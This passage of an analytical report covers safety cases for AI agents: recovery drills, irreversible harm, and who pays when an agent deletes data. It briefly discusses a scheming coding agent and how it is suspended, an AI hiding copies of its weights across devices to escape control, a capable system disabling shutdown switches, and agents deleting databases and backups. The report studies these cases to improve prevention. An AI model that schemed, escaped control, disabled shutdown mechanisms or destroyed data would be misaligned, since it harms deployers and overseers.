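Published work on AI safety cases has covered parts of recovery. The most detailed example is a draft safety case by Barrett and colleagues for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for the robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

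One claim in the draft is that RobotCorp will suspend the agent if it confirms that the agent is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals the company didn't intend. The company will then trace everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version of the code and withdraw it from every product build until someone has checked it again. As evidence, the draft calls for a real test in which the company sets off an alarm, runs the procedure, and records how long the suspension takes, whether the quarantine catches everything, and how often the alarm sounds for no reason. This test is close to a recovery drill, but nobody has run it, since RobotCorp doesn't exist and the draft is meant to help its managers decide whether to keep funding the work.

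The draft describes two limits of this procedure. Harmful code can remain in a build between its approval and its withdrawal, and suspending the agent does not affect robots already in customers' factories. For those robots, RobotCorp would audit the code and recall products if necessary, while physical limits on the robots would restrict the damage.

The draft contains no claims about restoring deleted data. It also leaves harm from the agent's honest mistakes, which would include an accident like the one at PocketOS, to a separate safety case outside the exercise. The omission is understandable in a study of scheming, but it makes the most detailed example of little use for the most common kind of destructive accident.

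*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework for governing agents that includes a "Fallbacks & Recovery" stage. When monitoring software detects something wrong, the agent switches to a restricted mode, such as read-only, and the system quarantines the tools and data involved. For example, a hospital's agent that tries to open the wrong patients' records could still summarise the records it is allowed to see. This is useful containment, but it doesn't restore what has been lost or damaged.

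The framework is more exact about stopping an agent than about restoring data. Deployers would commit in advance to a maximum time for halting the agent and a probability of success, for example 200 milliseconds with 99.9% reliability. The commitment would also include "recovery conditions", but Khan and colleagues don't spell these out. They set no such figures for restoring data and include no restoration test. Their safety cases draw on a register of risks and on tests before deployment, so a deployer could easily add a restoration drill to those tests. Their hospital agent can't change records, so there is little to restore. These omissions would matter more for an agent that trades on financial markets, which they also mention.

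In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest that when an advanced system used inside an AI company could threaten national security, the company should share its safety case with the government. Officials, the company and outside experts would then use the safety case to write a disaster resilience plan, which sets out who may do what in an emergency. The plan, ideally held by a government agency, would take effect after any incident that disproves the safety case or weakens one of its claims.

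That trigger would suit ordinary deployments too. If the shop's safety case claims that the agent can't reach the backups, and an engineer finds a credential that can, the shop should act before anything gets deleted. But Stix and colleagues use the safety case to write the plan without counting the plan as evidence in the safety case, so a company could have its safety case accepted before anyone had shown that the plan works. They recommend incident response exercises for staff, but set no recovery times or restoration tests. They worry mainly about an AI system that escapes human control or a small group that uses AI to seize power, rather than losses like a deleted database.

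### A sample recovery claim

The shop could write its own claim like this:

> If the agent deletes or corrupts data in the orders database, staff can restore an acceptable state within 4 hours 13 minutes of the damage, losing at most one hour of orders, in at least 95% of cases.

The times are the shop's recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO) that hourly backups could meet. The claim depends on several smaller ones. The last column of the table lists facts that would undermine a claim, which safety engineers call defeaters.

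| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the damage in time | Results of unannounced test deletions on a realistic copy of the system | Damage too slow to set off an alert, such as a few wrong addresses a day |
| A clean backup survives | A list of every credential the agent can find, and failed attempts to delete test backups with each | A new token or role that can delete backups |
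| Staff can get to the backup | A recent sign-in with the emergency account, and a test of the encryption key | A dead recovery mailbox, or a key stored in the locked account |
| Restoration finishes in time | Timed drills on the current system | A database that has outgrown the connection, or a failed drill |
| The restored data are correct and later work survives | A comparison with payment records, after a drill during which test customers kept ordering | Missing payments, or new orders that the restoration erased |

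Testing each of the five sub-claims to 95% isn't enough. If each were true 95% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work only 77% of the time. Each would have to reach about 99% for the whole chain to reach 95%. It is simpler for the shop to run the 59 drills on the whole chain, from an unannounced deletion to a checked database. The separate tests are still worth doing because they help engineers find out why a drill failed.

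The claim also needs a statement of what it doesn't cover. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves over time, recommends that anyone who claims a recovery state what they repaired and tested, what they couldn't access, and what remains uncertain. The shop might write that its drills don't cover the newsletter service, because another company holds those backups, and that the claim doesn't apply to sent emails, payments or leaked data. The survey also advises isolating the damaged material and recording where it spread before deleting it, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence of what happened.

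A recovery claim goes out of date. Barrett and colleagues tie their claim to one version of the model, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the tests have to be repeated before the agent can add code to the product again. If the shop switched to a new model, its timed drills could stand, because the model doesn't affect how long it takes to copy a database. The shop would need to repeat the search for credentials, because a more capable model may find a token that the old one missed. Lee and colleagues suggest connecting safety claims to live measurements. The shop's safety case could, for example, show the date and result of the latest restoration.

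### What if the developer cannot see the backups?

The shop can make this claim because it controls its own backups. The company that trained the model can't, because it may have millions of customers and not know which of them have a working backup. It may therefore seem unreasonable to expect evidence of recovery in that company's safety case.

A company that makes a part for a railway signalling system doesn't know every line that will use it, so it states the conditions under which its safety claim holds. Railway engineers call these safety application conditions, and whoever builds the full system has to meet them. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply something similar. They found that Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming was of limited use to a customer like RobotCorp. The argument assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model.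 It also concerned harm that Barrett and colleagues interpreted as more than $1 billion, far above what most customers could accept.

For recovery, a vendor's condition could read: "Do not give this agent credentials that can delete production data unless you keep a copy that those credentials cannot delete, and have restored from it in the past 90 days." The vendor's safety case would then cover the agent when deployers meet this condition, and each deployer would provide the evidence that they do. Waghmare and Sufi designed their reversibility classes in a similar way. When a deployer labels an action restorable because of a saved copy, the label depends on the deployer's promise to supply the backup, the recovery command and protection for other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi's software classifies the action but provides none of these.

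A railway has engineers whose job is to read the conditions of use, but a small shop may click past them when installing the agent. The vendor's software could guard against this by checking whether the agent's credentials can delete the backups, and refusing to start if they can. It would be harder to check automatically that someone at the shop knows how to restore the backups.

Platforms could also supply conditions. Railway's promise of 48 hours to reverse a deletion would be useful evidence in a customer's safety case if the customer knew exactly what it covered. If Railway had stated that the promise covers deleted volumes but not commands run inside a database, the science education business in Atlantic Canada would have known to make its own backups.

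## What can a safety case say about harm that cannot be undone?

The shop's recovery claim did not cover sent emails, payments or leaked data, because restoring a backup cannot undo them. Leaving them out was honest, but readers of the safety case still need to know why the agent won't cause such harm, for example by emailing the customer list to a stranger.

A safety case needs a narrow definition of irreversible harm, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs only one way, so an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working is gone for good. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) gives a narrower definition, under which a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever people can do is not enough.

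### Degrees of irreversibility

Some harm is physically impossible to reverse. Other harm is reversible in principle, but only at a cost nobody will pay. Still other harm is reversible only until a deadline. For example, Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours.

| Harm | What people can still do | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| A death | Compensate the family | Physically impossible to reverse |
| Leaked medical records | Close the link before anyone opens it | Reversible until someone reads them, then impossible |
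| A lost reputation | Publish a correction and wait | Partly reversible, often at prohibitive cost |
| A stolen AI model | Seize the thief's copy before it spreads | Reversible until it spreads, then prohibitively expensive |
| A collapsed institution | Rebuild it over decades | Prohibitively expensive, and harder once the people who ran it are gone |

Only death fits neatly into a single degree. The hospital may have only a few minutes to contain leaked records, and it may not know whether that deadline has passed. An access log showing that nobody opened the file is good evidence that the records are still private, and much stronger evidence than a recipient's promise to delete a copy.

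Recovering a stolen model means recovering its weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it. The developer still has its own copy, so the harm comes from what others do with theirs. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI system that hides pieces of its own weights on many people's devices. Replacing the network and computing equipment would almost certainly remove them, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage already threatened humanity's survival.

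*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks 11 categories of harm from most to least irreversible. Environmental harm comes first and financial harm last. Physical or medical harm includes death but comes third, behind damage to infrastructure, presumably because the category also includes minor injuries that heal. A hospital therefore has to look at specific outcomes, rather than a ranking like this, to decide which ones its safety case must rule out.

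A safety case also has to look beyond the single actions that Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes grade. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records. Staff can restore them from a backup, but in the meantime a patient may receive the wrong drug and die.

### Why review and rollback cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee split an agent's expected harm into probability, severity and blast radius. For irreversible harm, they prove that under their assumptions no amount of review or reversibility can make up for a lack of prevention.

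They assume that the total harm is the sum of its parts and that each control reduces a part by a known proportion. With enough review or rollback, a company can bring recoverable harm as close to zero as it likes. Only prevention reduces irreversible harm, and every irreversible event causes at least a fixed amount of loss. Finally, the company judges its risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. It calculates this for a limited list of attack scenarios and uses the worst result.

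Now suppose the company buys unlimited review and rollback. The recoverable harm disappears, but the irreversible harm is exactly as large as before. If that remainder is more than the company can accept, further spending on review and rollback is useless. The remainder has a minimum size:

expected shortfall ≥ smallest irreversible loss × min(1, p ÷ share of cases counted as worst)

Here p is the chance of an irreversible event in one session. Nagaraj and Lee's example is a customer service agent that can make irreversible transfers of at least $50,000. In the worst scenario, about 59 of every 10,000 sessions include such a transfer. The worst 1% of 10,000 sessions is 100 sessions. Even if review and rollback remove every other loss, 59 of those 100 still include a transfer, so the average is at least

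59 × $50,000 ÷ 100 = $29,500.

The company in the example accepts an average of no more than $2,500. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where most transfers are larger than the minimum, the average is about $148,000. As before, they invented the inputs.

A company that checked only the 99th percentile would look at the 100th-worst of the 10,000 sessions. Only 59 sessions have a loss, so the company would find no loss and might conclude that the agent was safe.

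Half of the theorem is close to true by definition, because rollback can't reduce harm that nobody can roll back. The assumption about review is more doubtful, because someone who reads an email before the agent sends it can stop a leak. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and describe their result as "not a universal law". If reviewers block 90% of the irreversible transfers, the minimum falls to $2,950, which is still too high. If they block 95%, it falls to $1,475, and the theorem no longer rules the design out. With the larger transfers in the simulation, though, reviewers would have to block more than 98%, which would be hard for people who approve requests all day.

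In another of their simulations, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but at a million sessions a year, about 660 irreversible events would still have got through. So the theorem overstates the case against review, but its practical advice still holds: a control that usually works is not enough where a single event is unacceptable.

If the company prevents its agent from making large transfers, it can still send them through a separate system that has its own authorisation and no AI agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the cheapest acceptable set of controls makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention costs four times as much per unit as review.

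A designer can do this calculation before building anything. The least reliable input is p, the chance of an irreversible event. Such events are rare, and attackers change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these numbers the main unsolved problem.

### The value of waiting

A deployer may need to withhold a permission only until more is known about the risk. Economists studying the loss of natural areas worked out the value of this kind of delay in the 1970s.

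*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people may later learn more about what they would lose. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

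Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn being present together.

Suppose a hospital could let an AI agent send anonymised patient records to researchers who ask for them. The service would be worth $1 million a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that outsiders could work out who the patients are, which would cause $8 million of harm whenever the records went out. A study will settle the question at the end of the first year. If the hospital starts now, the expected value is

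$2 million − 0.2 × $8 million = $0.4 million.

If it waits, it will start in the second year only if the study finds the records safe:

0.8 × $1 million + 0.2 × $0 = $0.8 million.

Starting now has a positive expected value, but waiting has twice that value. By waiting, the hospital would lose a year of benefits and avoid the harm entirely.

Without the study, the hospital would learn nothing by waiting. Starting in the second year would lose $0.6 million ($1 million − $1.6 million), so a hospital that waited would never start, and starting now would be the better choice. Waiting would also lose its advantage if the hospital could recall the records and undo all the harm. It could then start now and stop if the study found a problem, for an expected value of $1.8 million.

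*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on which tasks suit AI, warns that most AI systems rest on a kind of optimisation that undervalues keeping options open, because it treats each decision as a one-off calculation. Such a system would start sending records because of the $0.4 million.

Waiting doesn't always bring the information a deployer needs. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a company that only waits can see how the technology develops but learns nothing about how it would work in its own organisation. A limited pilot costs something, but it provides that knowledge and leaves the main decision open. The irreversible loss in that model is money spent on deployment, but when the danger is a disclosure, the pilot itself must not be able to cause it. The hospital could test its agent on made-up records, but sending real ones to even ten friendly researchers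 would be a disclosure.

### Sunstein's objection

Delay can cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein notes that if an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. The hospital's delay could be much worse, because some patients may die during the year of waiting if the records would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. In the example, waiting is better by $0.4 million, so starting now would be better if delay caused more than that amount in further expected harm.

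Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, so a rule requiring precautions against all of them would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Concern about irreversibility can also favour acting sooner. With climate change, waiting for more research may let irreversible damage build up, so cutting emissions early can preserve options.

This is a strong objection to a rule that an agent must never do anything irreversible, but a much weaker one to the economists' calculation, which can include the losses from delay. A hospital that refuses its agent a permission should therefore write down what patients lose as a result.

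The calculation also gives everything a price, and the $8 million for exposing patients includes an unstated judgment about what privacy is worth. Sunstein distinguishes losing an option from losing something different in kind, such as a species, which people can't simply replace with something of equal market value. Nagaraj and Lee set a separate limit on each kind of harm and, for similar reasons, let an institution make some of those limits absolute, so that no saving elsewhere can justify crossing them.

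### Losing control of an AI system

Gruetzemacher presents a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Its first question is whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

If recovering from damage by an AI system would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for it. They would first contain the system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity, then neutralise the threat, and then rebuild. Rebuilding has to come last because a hidden copy of the system could start again when the network comes back.

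How to contain an incident depends on its cause. If many AI systems have accidentally set off a chain reaction, automatic circuit breakers can stop it, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is actively resisting, officials have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. The most extreme step, shutting down the power supply, could itself harm billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medical care.

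If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless. Gruetzemacher proposes acting beforehand so that, in more situations, recovery would be extremely costly rather than impossible. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic permission from equipment that people control. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown switch that nobody can bypass through a computer.

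Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether people could still change course, as well as by its speed. If the electricity came back but a small group had gained permanent control, the recovery would be inadequate.

### Irreversibility as a probability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the word "irreversibility" for a probability. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Irreversibility is the chance of at least one of these, given that an AI-related catastrophe happens. The total risk is then

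P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × irreversibility + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe).

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of being irreversible. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe is then 0.2%. If there is also a 0.1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total chance of irreversible harm is 0.3%. Halving either the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that it is irreversible would reduce the total to 0.2%, but would not change the 0.1% chance of gradual loss.

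This number describes how likely a disaster is to become permanent, so a high value doesn't mean that one already has. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against calling a loss permanent just because nobody has recovered from it by some date. Anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why there is no realistic way left to recover.

The probability that a catastrophe would be permanent can also mislead if read alone. Suppose 10 of 100 possible catastrophes would be permanent, and better safeguards prevent 50 of the recoverable ones. The permanent share rises from 10% to 20%, even though the number of permanent catastrophes is unchanged and the total has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the whole risk. They give no estimates, and their formula only helps keep track of the parts of that risk.

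### Is recovery beside the point for the gravest risks?

One view is that planning for recovery is of little use against irreversible harm. Extinction would leave nobody to recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki write that people must prevent it rather than reverse it. An AI system capable of taking control might also disable the circuit breakers and shutdown switches first. Talk of recovery could also make a dangerous release seem more acceptable than it is.

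The opposing view is that many disasters are not permanent when they begin. Whether they become permanent depends partly on what survives, including people with the right skills, working institutions, and communications that don't rely on the damaged network. Gruetzemacher adds that preparation can make containment more likely. Leaders will hesitate to cut the power if millions might starve, so secure food supplies could make them more willing to act in time.

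Much of the disagreement arises because the two views apply to different moments. The first is right about extinction and about any situation in which people have already lost every means of regaining control. The second is right about the period before that, when a shutdown switch or an independent radio network could still change the outcome. The remaining dispute is about how long that period would last and whether such preparations would survive a capable opponent.

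Neither side has much evidence on this. Gruetzemacher's proposals are untested, and the examples assume that systems considered secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the framework omits incident detection and doesn't cover international cooperation in enough detail. Societies have survived enormous losses in past disasters, but none of those disasters involved a superintelligent adversary.

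Governments still have good reason to preserve the capacity to recover, since it could help in many kinds of disaster. But developers would be wrong to use that capacity as an argument for releasing a model, because they don't control the food supply or the power grid and can't test whether a country would recover from losing them.

### What to put in the safety case

A safety case can't rule out an outcome it doesn't specify. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind had argued that its model could not cause "severe harm", but had not defined the term or explained why it left out lesser harm. In other work, the company had said that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to choose their own thresholds: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

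Even clear thresholds of this kind measure only the size of a harm. A company that can repay a billion dollars still cannot reverse a single death. A safety case therefore needs a separate list of irreversible outcomes. The shop would list the disclosure of its customer table and a large payment to a stranger who disappears. A hospital would list deaths and leaked records, and a developer might list the theft of its model. If people can reverse an outcome only for a limited time, the list should give the deadline.

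For each item, the deployer should then rely on prevention alone. For example, the shop could claim that its agent can't disclose the customer table because it can open only one customer's record at a time and can email only that customer. To test this claim, engineers could try to send test records to an outside address using every credential the agent can find. If a person has to approve each message, the shop should measure how often reviewers catch planted mistakes and assume the approval step is no more reliable than that. Some risk will usually remain, and the safety case should state how much and who has accepted it.

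Backups should not count as evidence in this part of the safety case, even when they work perfectly. Suppose the hospital has shown in 59 drills that it can restore deleted allergy records within four hours. Those drills are evidence about the records, but a patient may need a drug in the first ten minutes. To argue that a deletion won't kill anyone, the hospital needs a safeguard that works during those minutes, such as an up-to-date printed allergy list on every ward.

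## Who must repair the damage under today's contracts and laws?

Even when a loss can be repaired, someone has to do the work and someone has to pay for it. Suppose a small firm runs a booking system for 40 hair salons. It uses Cursor, the coding agent from the PocketOS accident, running one of Anthropic's models, and keeps its database with AWS. The agent deletes the database and its recent backups, so the newest remaining copy is three weeks old. The firm spends $20,000 on rebuilding the bookings. The salons lose $40,000 in business because clients turn up at the same time or find nobody expecting them.

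The salons will turn to the firm, the only company in the chain they have a contract with. The firm has contracts with AWS and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. It has none with Anthropic, because Anysphere buys access to the model and resells it as part of Cursor.

### What the contracts promise

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets Cursor run code without confirming each step accepts all the risks, explicitly including data loss. A user who confirms each step is still responsible for judging whether the agent's suggestions are good. Anysphere excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and caps its liability for everything else at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates this version to 13 January 2026. Larger companies may have a separate agreement with Anysphere that replaces these terms.

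The AWS customer agreement, updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), requires AWS to take reasonable measures to help customers protect their data from accidental loss, but makes customers responsible for their own backups. Customers are also responsible for everything that happens under their account, whoever does it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. AWS excludes liability for "the value of your content", which is much of what the firm has lost, and caps its other liability at 12 months' fees for the service involved.

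If the firm pays $40 a month for Cursor and $300 a month for the database, the two caps come to

6 × $40 + 12 × $300 = $3,840,

or about 6% of the $60,000 loss. The firm probably wouldn't get even that much. It would first have to show that one of the companies had broken its contract, and AWS only carried out a valid command.

Buying the model directly would not have helped much. Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits the customer's needs and whether a person should review it. Anthropic lists lost data among the indirect damages it will not pay for, and caps its liability at 12 months' fees. A lawyer might argue that the $20,000 spent on rebuilding the bookings is a direct cost rather than "lost data", but the cap would still apply. For beta products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at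 $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents most directly. Users decide what access and authority to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does. They also have to provide oversight that suits the possible consequences. If the agent makes a wrong payment, the user has to raise it with the bank or payment company. OpenAI's main agreement with businesses took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, it excludes indirect damages and caps liability at 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes an exception to the cap for gross negligence, which could matter after an extremely reckless mistake.

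Replit hosts the databases its agent works on, and it gives business customers slightly more protection. In its commercial agreement of 26 February, Replit (2026) warrants that the platform will work materially as its documentation describes, and the documentation makes Replit responsible for backing up the databases it manages. A customer whose backups did not exist could therefore argue that Replit had broken this warranty, but could recover at most 12 months' payments. Non-commercial users have less protection, because Replit's terms dated 3 August 2026, which ConductAtlas quotes, exclude even direct damages as far as the law allows.

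| Company | Who checks the agent's work | Backups | Limit on what the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer | No duty on Anthropic | 12 months' fees, or less for beta products |
| OpenAI | Customer | No duty on OpenAI | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Customer | No duty on Anysphere | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Replit, business customers | Customer | Replit, for databases it manages | 12 months' fees |
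| AWS | Customer | Customer | 12 months' fees for the service involved |

None of these companies promises to help restore data that an agent has deleted. Replit offers free standard support, but only through a web ticket. Another vendor, Cognition, disclaims more than most. Its *Master Services Agreement* rejects all liability for the consequences when a customer accepts output or fails to review it.

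The vendors offer more protection against intellectual property claims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Replit all agree to defend business customers against some claims that the AI's output infringes. A vendor may therefore pay a customer's lawyers in a dispute over ten lines of copied code, but owe the same customer almost nothing for a deleted database. One likely reason is that the vendor knows how it built the model, but not which credentials a customer will give the agent or how much the customer's data is worth.

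The firm may also have to pay when outsiders bring claims against its provider. If the salons sued AWS, the firm would have to defend AWS and cover its losses, because AWS customers agree to do this for claims about their use of the service. The cap does not apply to what the firm would owe. Replit's business customers likewise have to defend Replit if their use of the platform harms someone else. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement had a similar rule for claims about applications that customers build with its models.

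Small businesses usually have to accept these terms as written, while a large bank may be able to negotiate. The terms are not unique to AI. ConductAtlas found liability clauses of this general type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

### When the platform also supplies the agent

Cloud companies divide duties under a "shared responsibility" model. The provider looks after the buildings, the machines and the software that runs them, while the customer looks after its own data, settings and permissions. With a managed database, the provider does more, such as installing updates. If an employee of the booking firm deletes a table, the firm is responsible for the loss under this model, because the provider's equipment worked.

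This division is reasonable as long as only the customer can act on the customer's side. It doesn't fit an agent that the platform supplies, because the provider builds the agent, which then works inside the customer's data.

Replit has published a table that divides responsibility between itself and the customer. Replit is responsible for the process of generating code and for the software around the model. The customer owns the resulting code, is responsible for it, and must review it and approve sensitive actions, such as publishing an app. Replit handles incidents on its platform, but the customer handles those that start in the customer's own application or data because, according to Replit, only the customer knows what "fixed" means for that application.

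It is a good reason for ordinary bugs, but the accident that hit Lemkin's database fits both halves of the table. Replit's agent issued the command on Replit's platform, so it could count as a platform incident. But the lost data was the customer's, and the customer is supposed to supervise the agent, so the repair could also be the customer's responsibility. In practice Replit had the checkpoints and Lemkin had the rollback button, so nobody had to settle who was responsible, as a customer without a working checkpoint would have to.

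AWS has the same difficulty with Kiro, the agent involved in an AWS outage in December 2025. Under the AWS contract, a customer is responsible for activity under its account, including that of its employees, contractors and other third parties. Kiro is not the customer's employee, and it would be odd to call it a third party in a contract with AWS, which built it. If Kiro deleted a customer's data, the customer could argue that AWS had caused the loss, and AWS could answer that the customer had given Kiro the permission it used.

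Vercel, which hosts websites and sells its own AI agent, changed its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account. The change covers both Vercel's AI and tools from other companies that the customer has connected. Treating the two together is convenient for Vercel, but customers have much less power to inspect or change Vercel's agent than one they installed themselves.

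### The EU's new product liability rules

A contract can limit only some kinds of claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. If a vendor builds its agent around another company's model, the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

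The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of restoring it. The 1985 directive it replaces was written for physical goods and did not mention data. An agent already on sale before the new rules begin can come under them later if it is substantially modified, such as by a major update, because the modified agent counts as a new product.

None of this helps the booking firm, because only individuals can claim under the directive, which also excludes data used for professional purposes. The salons' bookings are business records, so even a hairdresser who trades as an individual cannot claim for them.

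The exclusion is stricter for data than for physical property. The directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes data that has any professional use. Suppose a defective product ruins a laptop that a freelance translator uses for both work and private life. The translator can claim for the laptop, but not for an address book on it that holds both friends and clients. The EU's lawmakers made the rule for data stricter to avoid a large number of lawsuits.

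A private owner has much stronger protection. If an agent covered by the new rules wiped out a European family's photographs, as happened to Davidov's family photographs in February 2026, the family could claim compensation from the vendor. They would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A vendor cannot use its terms to limit this liability, so a $100 cap would not apply to the family's claim.

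The family might still receive no compensation if it got the photographs back for free. Under the directive's preamble, deleted data do not automatically count as a financial loss if the owner can retrieve them at no cost, for example from a backup, or if a company restores them. Davidov recovered the photographs through iCloud and so would probably have had little to claim. A good undo feature could therefore reduce what a vendor has to pay consumers.

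Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. Countries generally can't make these rules stricter or looser, so the exclusion of professional data should be the same throughout the EU. They can still protect businesses through their ordinary contract and negligence laws.

### Contract and negligence claims in the United States and Britain

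The salons' best claim is against the firm for breach of contract. In Britain, a business that supplies a service normally has to use reasonable care and skill, and many American courts read a similar duty into service contracts. The firm could easily have breached that duty by giving an agent the power to delete both the bookings and their backups, and blaming the agent would not help it much.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot destroyed nothing. But a court would probably treat an agent's deletion of data the same way, because the firm chose the agent and gave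 it the credentials.

The firm could then try to recover its costs from Anysphere or AWS, but the liability caps could limit how much it gets. British courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms. In *St Albans v ICL*, a software error led a council to set its local tax too low and lose more than £1 million. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap. A cap of $240 looks harder to defend, though an arbitrator might think it reasonable for a $40 subscription sold with a warning about data loss.

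Anthropic's British business customers may be unable to use this argument because of the choice of law in their contracts. They contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. The British rules on unreasonable terms generally don't apply to a contract governed by foreign law unless the choice of law was an attempt to avoid them.

American courts are more willing to enforce a cap on liability between businesses. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the United States. Under that law, a contract can generally limit damages for ordinary carelessness, but the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that it can't limit them for wilful injury. Gross negligence falls between the two, and Delta Air Lines is relying on it in a lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers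 in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike says the contract limits its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's claims to go ahead, including the one for gross negligence. No AI agent was involved, but a vendor that released an agent without basic tests could face the same argument.

Without a contract, the salons would have to sue Anysphere, Anthropic or AWS for negligence. They would need to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed in that duty and that the failure caused their loss. The duty of care is the hardest to show, because courts in both countries are reluctant to award compensation for lost money when nobody has been hurt and no physical property has been damaged. A deleted database may not count as physical property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English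 Court of Appeal held that a database was not something a person could physically possess.

California has sometimes allowed exceptions. In 1979 its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had lost it business, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. In 2019 the court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak claim their lost income. The salons are closer to the businesses near the leak, because Anthropic has never heard of them, whereas the builder knew whose restaurant it was disrupting.

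None of the accidents described so far seems to have led to a court judgment, so these predictions are based on older cases. Judgments may remain rare because Anthropic and OpenAI both require business customers to take disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. With liability capped at a few thousand dollars, many customers would also spend more on a lawyer than they could win.

### Paying for a loss and restoring what was lost

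A duty to pay for a loss does not oblige anyone to restore the data. The booking firm needs the data back within hours, because the salons open again the next morning. Two years later, a court can award the cost of rebuilding the bookings, but the clients will already have missed their appointments.

British and American courts normally award money. They can order a company to carry out its promise, but usually only if money would be an inadequate remedy. The firm might persuade a judge that money couldn't make up for its lost bookings, but none of the contracts contains a promise to restore them that the judge could enforce. A claimant also has to take reasonable steps to limit the loss, so the firm can't claim for losses it could have avoided by restoring a usable backup.

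Under section 249 of the German Civil Code, whoever owes compensation must in principle restore the situation that would have existed without the damage. In many cases the injured person can ask for the cost of the repair instead, and if restoration is impossible, they are owed compensation in money. The rule applies only once someone is liable, so it would not require a vendor with no liability to repair the damage.

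Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers digital content that damages a consumer's device or other digital content. If reasonable care would have avoided the damage, the seller must either repair it or pay appropriate compensation. The seller chooses which, and must make any repair within a reasonable time and at its own expense. Businesses such as the salons can't use this rule.

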